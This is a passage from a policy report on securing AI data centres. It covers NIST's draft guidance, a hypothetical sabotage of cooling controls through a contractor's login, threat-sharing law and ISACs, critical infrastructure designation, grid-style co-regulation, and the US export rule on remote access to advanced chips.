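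The draft covers tenants, model owners and operators in about a sentence each. Tenants need privacy for their data and applications, model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators must guard against malicious code and attacks by tenants. These are mostly needs rather than duties, and the draft does not settle who must meet them. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets the draft as making security a shared responsibility, with operators responsible for most of it. That fits the recommendations, most of which only an operator could carry out.

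NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects it to appear in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. An operator that ignores the draft now may therefore have to follow it later to sell to the federal government.

The draft covers only the computing environment, which is the last three of the seven layers. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, although they describe some supply chain and insider threats. NIST's July workshop had sessions on the parts they leave out, so work on those has at least begun.

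NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The publication page for Guo and Tomlinson's draft listed no later version in late August, and none seems to have appeared since.

### A contractor with access to the cooling controls

Suppose the building in the example holds 2,000 servers, which contain 16,000 chips and draw about 20 megawatts. The property company pays a firm to maintain the cooling, and one of the firm's engineers can log in to the controls from home. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, somebody uses that login to close the valves that bring in chilled water.

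The servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Assume that each weighs 130 kg and absorbs about as much heat as the same weight of steel, or 0.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree:

2,000 × 130 kg × 0.5 kJ/kg per °C = 130,000 kJ per °C

20,400 kW ÷ 130,000 kJ per °C ≈ 0.16 °C per second

At about 9°C a minute, the servers could be 30°C hotter in just over three minutes. The cold water left in the pipes would delay this, and the chips would automatically slow down to prevent damage. Still, the companies would have only minutes to respond, which may not be enough time to find the right phone number.

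The neocloud would notice first, because the controllers in its servers report temperatures constantly. It could see that the whole hall was overheating but not why. The property company's system would record a valid command from an authorised user, so the company's night staff would need the maintenance schedule to see that anything was wrong. The developer would notice only when its training run slowed or stopped.

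Only the property company can reopen the valves and block the login. The neocloud can shut down its servers to protect the hardware, but that causes the outage the saboteur wanted. The developer can restart from its last saved copy if it has rented other chips. The neocloud therefore has to alert the property company quickly, but the lease may not require anyone there to respond.

Something like this happened by accident in October 2023, when a contractor upgrading the cooling system at an Equinix data centre in Singapore sent a signal that closed the valves from the chilled water tanks. The building overheated, and the banks DBS and Citibank lost services for hours. The government later told Parliament that about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals had failed. Both banks had backup data centres, but technical faults stopped them from switching over fully.

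A saboteur who raised the water temperature by a few degrees and left it there would be harder to catch. If the extra heat pushed the yearly failure rate from the 5% assumed earlier to 7%, the site would lose about three chips a day instead of two. The neocloud might suspect a bad batch and complain to Nvidia. The property company would have a record of the temperature change but wouldn't know how many chips were failing. Either company could probably work out what had happened if it had both the temperature and failure records.

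Governments also lack some of the information they need to protect data centres. An intelligence service might learn that a hostile state has recruited someone at a maintenance firm, but it has no list of the buildings whose cooling that firm can control.

Neither RAND's levels nor the NIST draft closes these gaps. RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, which closing a valve doesn't involve, and NIST has left cooling controls for later. The SL5 draft would have someone escort the engineer inside the secure rooms, but that doesn't help if he logs in from home to control pumps outside those rooms. The remedies are fairly cheap. The property company could enable the engineer's login only during scheduled work, require a second person to approve any unusual change, and share its water temperatures with the neocloud.

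### Do operators already have reason enough?

Large operators have a lot to lose from poor security. The 16,000 chips in the example would cost about $500 million at the H100 price given earlier, and they earn nothing while switched off. A developer that loses its weights gives a competitor the product of an expensive training run. If these losses are enough to make companies protect their sites properly, governments have little reason to interfere.

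Some evidence supports this view. Many of RAND's experts thought that companies had already adopted many of the measures in its report, especially at the lower security levels. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing, which no law required either company to do. Being thanked does not mean they endorse the draft.

RAND nevertheless warned that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. This judgement was based largely on interviews and is now more than two years old. RAND's report also lists organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. Those breaches are better evidence that security is difficult than that organisations lack the motive to provide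 it.

Part of the problem may be that willing companies don't know what to build. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind widely used standards don't hold at these sites. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank New America, found that people had mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary ones. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still reported a lack of established standards. A good standard would help even if every operator already had the right incentives.

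The measures at security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2) are mostly good practice, and a company that skips them is likely to suffer for it. At SL4 and SL5, the company also has to accept slower research and less convenient tools. It will weigh these drawbacks against its own potential losses, which leave out the harm to everyone else if a hostile state gets the model. RAND similarly argues that letting each organisation set its own security goals works well enough when only that organisation's money is at stake.

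Shared buildings weaken the commercial incentive to protect against even ordinary attackers. If the lease caps damages at a few months' rent, the property company stands to lose far less than the $500 million that the chips in its hall are worth, and it may not know the value of the developer's model. The neocloud has more to lose but doesn't control the building's doors or pumps.

The claim is therefore fairly convincing for a company like Microsoft that owns every layer and wants to stop thieves and outages. It is much weaker for shared sites and for attacks by states. A neocloud will buy firewalls and spare servers without prompting, but it can't require its landlord's contractor to get a second signature before closing a valve.

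## Sharing threat information and writing standards together

Every other customer of the maintenance firm would want to know about the stolen login used to close a building's cooling valves, but someone has to tell them. To spread such knowledge, companies and governments exchange warnings and write security standards together, and governments give some industries a special status and extra help. These arrangements are cheap and fairly undemanding, but most of them work only if companies choose to take part.

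### The route of one warning

Suppose the maintenance firm looks after 30 other buildings. By Monday afternoon the property company's security staff know that the login came from a rented server abroad, and that a malicious program on the engineer's laptop had copied his password. The server's internet address and the program's digest are threat indicators, technical details that help others recognise the same attack. Staff at another building could search their records for both within minutes.

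The property company's lawyer must first approve the warning. The neocloud may claim damages for the outage, and a written account of the stolen login would help its case. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly removes this worry by barring lawsuits over the sharing of an indicator, provided the company follows the Act's procedures and removes personal details unrelated to the threat. But the neocloud could still sue over the careless remote access itself, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against sending the warning.

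If the lawyer agrees, the company can send the indicators to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which companies in one sector exchange threat information with each other and with government. The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, has data centre operators as members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). An ISAC's analysts can remove the company's name, compare the report with others and send it on. Some ISACs mark reports using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share them. Visner (2026) told Congress that the Space ISAC, which serves satellite companies, does this.

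The members of an ISAC compete with each other, so they also have to consider antitrust law. The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange threat information but doesn't permit boycotts or swaps of prices and customer lists. Members may tell each other about the stolen login, but they can't agree to drop the maintenance firm.

The government should get the warning too, because it may know who rented the server. Suppose an intelligence agency has been reading the attackers' messages and knows which buildings they plan to attack next. Those messages are classified, and a data centre manager is unlikely to have a security clearance. The agency can cut the warning down to the address, the digest and an instruction to look for both, but officials need time to approve that. The shortened version also omits that a hostile state has picked the manager's building, which is the fact that would make the manager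 act at once.

In a shared data centre, a warning about an attack on the cooling pumps may reach a tenant but not the landlord who runs them. The landlord may not belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for IT firms, and the tenant may receive the warning with a label that forbids passing it on. If a company reports an attack and hears nothing useful in return, it also has less reason to report the next one.

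The 2015 Act deals with part of the liability problem and most of the antitrust problem, but it can't make the government declassify faster or send better replies. It also protects a company from lawsuits only if the first report to the federal government goes through the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, which is awkward when the department is the less active partner. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that CISA, the department's cyber agency, had been largely silent since a partial government shutdown began, while the IT-ISAC's data centre members were in regular contact with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia.

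The Act helps even less with smuggled chips. A distributor with a false address doesn't threaten a computer system, so a warning about it isn't a threat indicator. Two server makers might want to compare customer lists if they suspect one smuggler is buying from both under different names, but the Act expressly excludes customer lists.

### Short extensions in Congress

On 4 December 2026 the 2015 Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It then lapsed during that autumn's shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since renewed it through temporary funding bills.

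A long renewal of the Act has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials, CISA.

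Congress could bypass him by extending the Act through the annual defence package. The House version would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Chip Security Act is meant to pass in the same package. If the extension is dropped, another temporary funding bill could include a short one. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing temporary funding that would last until late March.

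The lapses seem to have done less damage than industry feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense. An established member has already paid its lawyers and built its connections, while a neocloud founded last year would have to do both under a law that might soon expire.

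Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act for AI. He thinks its definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add attacks on AI models, such as distillation, to them.

### The system that lost its users

The 2015 Act also required the government to receive and distribute indicators automatically. CISA's system for this, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), passes them between computers so that an address can be blocked without someone first reading an email. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has reviewed the system several times and found poor results.

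The number of participants in CISA's threat sharing programme fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. CISA had also done too little to recruit and keep organisations that supply data.

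If one contributor's departure caused most of the 93% fall, a few large suppliers had been providing most of the information and everyone else had mainly been receiving it. Participation and the volume of indicators had both risen in 2019 and 2020, but the inspector general found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). It is difficult to act on an internet address without knowing who used it, when and for what. Attackers also change addresses often, so an operator that blocks every address on the list may block innocent users.

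All of this happened while the Act was fully in force. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it was not enough to keep people using AIS. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but still had no final plan for the system's future, which a data centre operator would want to see before deciding whether to connect.

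### An ISAC for AI?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new ISAC for AI security. In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said a draft memo on how to set it up was circulating within the government, but there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre does not appear to have opened since. Separately from the government's plan, a private organisation in Florida launched its own "AI-ISAC" in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

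IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government should use the centres it already has. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is probably right about data centres, since their operators already belong to IT-ISAC and attackers mostly get in by ordinary means such as stolen passwords. A new centre makes more sense for threats to the AI models themselves, which a firm that runs pumps or server racks would rarely see.

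In August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single vendor could control the findings. Reports of near misses would be particularly valuable because a company has little reason to publish an attack that failed.

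The US government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how it works. For example, if an AI developer's model finds a flaw in the small controller that lets administrators restart a server remotely, Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and new. It then passes the flaw to the controller's maker through an existing disclosure platform and helps get the repair to operators. One report could protect thousands of servers at unrelated sites. Federal News Network reports that industry groups told Congress Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act's protections, so a lapse in the Act could weaken it too.

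### What critical infrastructure status changes

In US law, critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts it into 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology. Each sector has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, which studies the sector's risks and works with companies in the sector.

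Critical infrastructure status mostly brings companies help, and it creates no general duty to build fences or vet guards. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, companies can get security software, help after an attack and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. The status also affects how agencies prioritise their limited resources.

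A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, requires CISA to write reporting rules for the 16 sectors. Under the proposed rule, companies would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says that the final version had gone to the White House for review by 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027. The rule would generally exempt small businesses. The neocloud with 16,000 chips is unlikely to qualify, but the attack began on the laptop of an engineer at its cooling maintenance firm, which might be exempt.

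Data centres have no critical infrastructure sector of their own, and on 29 April 2026 a House homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on whether they should. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, said that the present system "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for data centre risks, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the subcommittee that the security of data centres deserves as much attention as the debate over building them. His written testimony, published by the foundation as *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), concerns how the Department of Homeland Security should modernise its role for the existing communications and IT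 sectors.

The same subcommittee held another hearing in early June, on AI and cyber security more broadly. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists witnesses from Google's threat intelligence group and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

In August Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a wider change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* asks the president to make AI the 17th sector. The sector would include model developers, AI data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the services that deliver AI to customers. The group applies a four-part test that CISA devised:

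1. The sector's parts must perform common functions for the economy, government or society.
2. Their disruption must have debilitating effects.
3. Existing rules and agencies must fail to manage the risks.
4. The sector must stand to gain from the coordination that the status brings.

AI data centres pass the second test more easily each year, as hospitals, banks and armed forces come to depend on them. The third test is harder to pass because many data centre operators arguably already belong to the IT sector, where CISA is the lead agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation counters that AI faces threats that other sectors don't, such as the theft of model weights and poisoned training data. That is a decent argument for treating AI developers separately, but a weak one for data centres whose main problems are fire, theft and compromised contractor passwords.

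The government's 2024 refusal to make space its own critical infrastructure sector is also a precedent against the proposal. Officials said that space systems were already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that AI, too, is used across finance, energy and government, but concludes that it should have its own sector. Space companies have cooperated despite the refusal, which suggests that an industry can get some of the benefits without the designation. Visner testified that the Space ISAC has run a watch centre in Colorado since 2023 and has agreements with authorities in several countries.

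Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who would lead an AI sector, and the Commerce and Treasury departments have already taken larger roles in AI policy. CyberScoop describes a quicker route through ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026. It allows CISA to call urgent meetings with companies and its director to add individual firms to existing sectors. CISA could use it to bring in large neoclouds without waiting for a presidential order. ANCHOR-CI replaces an older forum, scrapped by the administration in 2025, under which officials and companies could hold such meetings in private. In February the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) urged the department to explain how the new programme's protections compare with the old ones. Companies will want that explanation before they discuss their vulnerabilities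 in front of competitors.

### Status first and duties later in Britain

The British government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition since 2015. Operators got a dedicated team of officials, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre and better coordination with the emergency services. The designation gave them no new duties, and at that stage it did about as much as the American one.

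The duties are in a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in Parliament in November 2025. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, enough to run about 780 H100s. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own business. Operators would have to manage their security risks and report serious incidents within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At the end of April 2026, Bloomberg Government still listed Britain among the countries considering such rules. The bill may have progressed since then, but many of its duties would need further regulations before they applied.

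Two of its provisions would help in the cooling valve example. A data centre operator would have to notify customers likely to be affected by an incident, so the neocloud would no longer depend on its lease for that notice. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, which might include a maintenance firm that serves 31 buildings. Under the American rule, reports go to CISA, and whether customers are told depends on their contracts.

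### What the June order asks for

Most joint work on AI security standards produces advice, such as NIST's draft on AI data centres. In May 2026, NIST and several industry bodies formed a coalition called MOSAIC to make their separate guidance on AI security consistent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). This work is useful because a neocloud with three security staff can't read six overlapping guides, but the neocloud can still ignore the resulting guidance.

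The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, keeps to the voluntary approach. It directs agencies to act and invites companies to cooperate. The law firm Morgan Lewis summarises the directives and invitations in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

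Agencies had 30 days to speed up their work defending military and civilian government computer systems. CISA must issue binding directives to civilian agencies and make it easier for critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and local utilities, to get AI security tools. The Treasury had to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The Justice Department must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Officials must develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

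Developers of those models may give the government early access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before they release them to trusted partners. In return, the government must use confidentiality, cyber security and insider-risk controls to protect what it receives. Under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licences or compulsory approval before release.

Cooperation under the order mainly concerns software and models. Morgan Lewis mentions no new duty for data centre owners, and nothing about guards, cooling or chip inventories. The order's terms for early access could still be a model for other exchanges. A company asked to show officials its chip inventory or site plans would want the same written promises about who may see them and how the government will protect them.

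The administration has since looked at ways to encourage more reporting. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how critical infrastructure companies could disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Do the wrong companies volunteer?

Critics of voluntary schemes say that they attract mainly the companies that need them least. A firm with a large security team can spare people for meetings and has little to hide, while one with two overworked engineers lacks the time and may not want to show outsiders its problems. Shell companies that plan to disappear within a few months won't join at all.

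There is little direct evidence on who joins voluntary schemes, but what exists is consistent with the criticism that they attract those who need them least. Daniel thinks legal uncertainty discourages newcomers in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic staff advised on the draft standard for the highest security level, and both companies already had security teams. The customers who installed Nvidia's tracking software before it was compulsory were probably not smuggling chips.

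This objection is weaker against information sharing than against standards. Skilled companies detect more attacks, so an ISAC needs them as members, and their warnings can protect a careless firm that has never contributed anything. The difficulty is getting the warnings to that firm. An ISAC could publish the less sensitive threat indicators, and the government could keep a list with one security contact for every large site who can be reached at night. Neither step would require the careless firm to volunteer much.

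A voluntary standard protects only the companies that follow it, and an attacker can target the others. Suppose a developer runs copies of the same model at ten sites, nine of which meet a good standard. A thief needs only one copy and will try the tenth site, so the standard makes theft hardly any more difficult. It helps much more against a saboteur who wants to stop all ten sites.

For threats such as model theft, someone has to make the reluctant minority of companies follow the standards. Customers can do this through contracts, and governments through licence conditions. Another option is to keep the industry's role in writing the standards but make them compulsory.

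### How the electricity industry writes its own law

Under co-regulation, industry drafts binding rules, and a public authority approves and enforces them. The best-known security example is the North American electricity grid.

For decades, the reliability rules for North America's power grid were voluntary. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the rules. Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit set up by the industry, now drafts them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them for the United States, and Canadian authorities decide for Canada.

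FERC or almost anyone else can propose a new rule. A team of industry engineers writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Companies then vote in groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. The draft needs roughly a two-thirds majority, averaged across the groups, so the biggest companies can't simply outvote the others. NERC's board adopts the rule and sends it to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back but can't rewrite it, although it can order NERC to produce a rule on a particular subject. Regional bodies then audit the companies. Fines can exceed $1 million per day for each violation, and in 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security rules.

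This process can take months or years. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to write a physical security rule within 90 days, and approved the rule that November. FERC ordered a rule on supply chain security in July 2016, but it did not come into force until October 2020. An AI data centre might replace most of its chips in those four years.

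Industry drafting also left a large gap in the first cyber rules, which FERC approved in 2008. Companies could decide which of their assets were critical, and the strictest rules applied only to those. In 2009 NERC's security chief reported that only 29% of generator owners and operators had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' own judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power plant. The first draft of any data centre rule should therefore set its threshold in megawatts or chips, so that operators cannot argue that their own sites don't matter.

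### Would the model suit data centres?

| | Electricity grid | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| How trouble spreads | A fault at one company can black out its neighbours in seconds | Mostly through shared suppliers, software and power lines |
| Who pays for security | Many utilities can recover the cost through regulated prices | Operators compete, so they may have to absorb it |
| Who controls a site | Usually one utility | Often a landlord, a neocloud and a developer |
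| Who could approve the rules | FERC | No agency with similar powers |
| Whether the business can move abroad | Hardly at all | To a large extent |

Utilities accept rules that their competitors help to write mainly because each of them suffers if its neighbour is careless. Data centres depend less on one another. If a neocloud in Ohio loses its cooling, one in Texas may even gain customers. They share more risk when they use the same maintenance firm or host the same model, so shared contractors and shared models are good places for common rules to start.

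Data centres can also endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, which removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a sudden loss on that scale could destabilise a whole region's power. NERC could cover how data centres connect to the grid within its present work, but regulating who may enter the server room would require new legal powers.

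Cost is a fairer objection to some measures than to others. Requiring a second approval before anyone closes a cooling valve costs almost nothing, but shielded rooms and guards with government clearances are so expensive that a neocloud required to pay for them might build in another country instead. Co-regulation therefore suits basic measures, such as control of remote access, checks on staff, prompt incident reports and accurate inventories. It works poorly for imposing defences against the most capable states, because the industry would have to vote on threats that most of its members aren't cleared to hear about.

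The voting system could help with shared buildings. Suppose landlords, neoclouds, large cloud companies and AI developers each formed a group, and a draft rule on contractors' logins won the support of 50%, 40%, 100% and 90% of them:

(50 + 40 + 100 + 90) ÷ 4 = 70%

The rule would pass the two-thirds test and bind the landlords and neoclouds that voted against it. They would still have had a say in the draft, so the people who run the pumps could have pointed out any requirement that made no sense. Weighting votes by capacity would be worse, because a few large cloud companies could write rules that suited themselves and burdened smaller rivals.

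Congress would have to choose the public authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies. CISA now relies largely on companies to report their failures, and they may report less if it can also punish them. NERC has long had the same conflict in the electricity industry, where it both runs the ISAC and enforces the rules. It forbids ISAC staff to pass what companies tell them to enforcement staff. If CISA both collected companies' reports and enforced standards, it would need a similar barrier before its first audit.

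## Making security a condition of chips, sites and contracts

Under conditional access, a government grants a company something valuable, such as an export licence, public land or a contract, and in return the company accepts security measures and lets the government check them. The United States can use this approach where its legislation doesn't reach. Congress could make a data centre landlord in Ohio follow a rule on contractors' logins, but it has no such power in Johor. However, data centre operators in Johor want US permission to buy advanced AI chips, and the United States can attach terms to that permission.

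A government might want data centres to require a second approval before anyone closes a cooling valve. A general legal duty would bind every operator, while a voluntary pledge would let operators quietly drop the measure. Under conditional access, an operator could refuse the measure but would then go without the chips, land or contract. These conditions affect only companies that want what the government has, but some of those companies are in countries where its laws don't otherwise apply.

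American export controls legally require a Californian company that sells servers to follow the licence rules. For the foreign data centre that buys the servers, the same rules work more like terms of sale, which it accepts if it wants the servers.

### The remote access rule

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of these chips, as operators there built data centres to serve customers in China.

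The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence if a seller knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

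The rule can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that it doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because those chips have not been exported.

The licence requirement can also apply after delivery. If a Norwegian data centre takes on a large Chinese AI company as a customer two years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies even to operators that had no part in importing the hardware, and American operators are not exempt. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one risk restrictions on their future purchases.

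The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese shopping app can use any number of chips in Thailand to decide which shoes to show people, if the supplier files a report with BIS. It cannot use them to write advertisements, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that another passage in the rule seems to require a licence for existing recommender services after 90 days, so operators should ask BIS before relying on the exception.

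### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia claims 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers. They would cost about $24 million at the H100 price given earlier and draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling. At a site with 16,000 H100s, a restricted customer would cross the threshold by renting less than 5% of the chips. In May 2025, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new threshold covers much smaller arrangements.

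Customers need fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold, which National Law Review calculates at 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72, so three racks would stay just below the threshold and a fourth would exceed it. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will bring smaller customers under the rule.

The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta for the same training run, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence.

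It is less clear how to count several customers. Katten advises operators to track the computing power allocated to each customer group, but WilmerHale describes counting all the access that restricted companies receive at a site. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s from one neocloud. Each firm is under the threshold, but together they rent 10,000 chips, about 13 times the limit. A cautious operator will count them together until BIS settles the question.

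### Knowing the customer's customer

A seller needs a licence only if it knows of the prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. This could reward sellers who ask no questions, so the rule specifies what BIS expects them to find out.

Suppose a Californian server maker wants to sell 500 servers to a neocloud in Norway. The server maker must ask how the neocloud checks its customers, and keep enough information about those checks to show BIS. The checks must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. If one customer is a Dublin start-up that rents 900 H100s and has a parent company in Shanghai, the server maker needs a licence to sell to the neocloud, even though neither the neocloud nor the start-up is in China.

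The neocloud must check its customers' clients too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. A French firm with no Chinese owners could therefore bring the neocloud over the threshold through one such contract.

The neocloud may refuse to answer, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality, as most Malaysian operators reportedly have. Under the rule, it is a red flag if the neocloud refuses or is unable to provide the information. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the red flag "presumptively establishes" the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, unless the server maker resolves it. In practice, the server maker must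 get answers some other way, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

This is the most useful part of the rule for security because it gives sellers a reason to ask the questions the government wants answered. Officials in Washington would struggle to question every data centre in the world, but each one has to deal with a supplier that wants to stay out of trouble. However, the supplier can only pass on what it is told, and complete but false answers raise no red flag, as allegedly happened with false paperwork in the Super Micro case.

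Even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the buyer that a licence would be required to serve restricted companies above the threshold later. A distributor could not then plausibly claim that it had not been told about the rule.

### Five countries and a monthly report

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS says these countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion, and Commerce can add others.

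A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from this requirement. Microsoft can have chips shipped to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but the exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the next month. The National Law Review (2026) summary of the rule lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
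- the final destination and any other end users
- the product's export classification, name and stock number
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

These reports will give BIS a fairly current count of what American companies ship to the five countries. They fall short of a chip registry because they do not include serial numbers. If Microsoft's suppliers report 8,000 chips sent to Johor and police later find one of them in Shenzhen, the police won't be able to trace it from the reports alone. Adding serial numbers would be little extra work for exporters, since server makers already have them.

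The exemption doesn't remove the limit on remote access. Microsoft could receive the chips in Malaysia without a licence but would still need one before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese AI developer.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

For years BIS told companies that export law did not cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. On this view, a cloud company exports nothing because it sends its customer no chip, software or technology.

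BIS itself seemed to think it needed a new law, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

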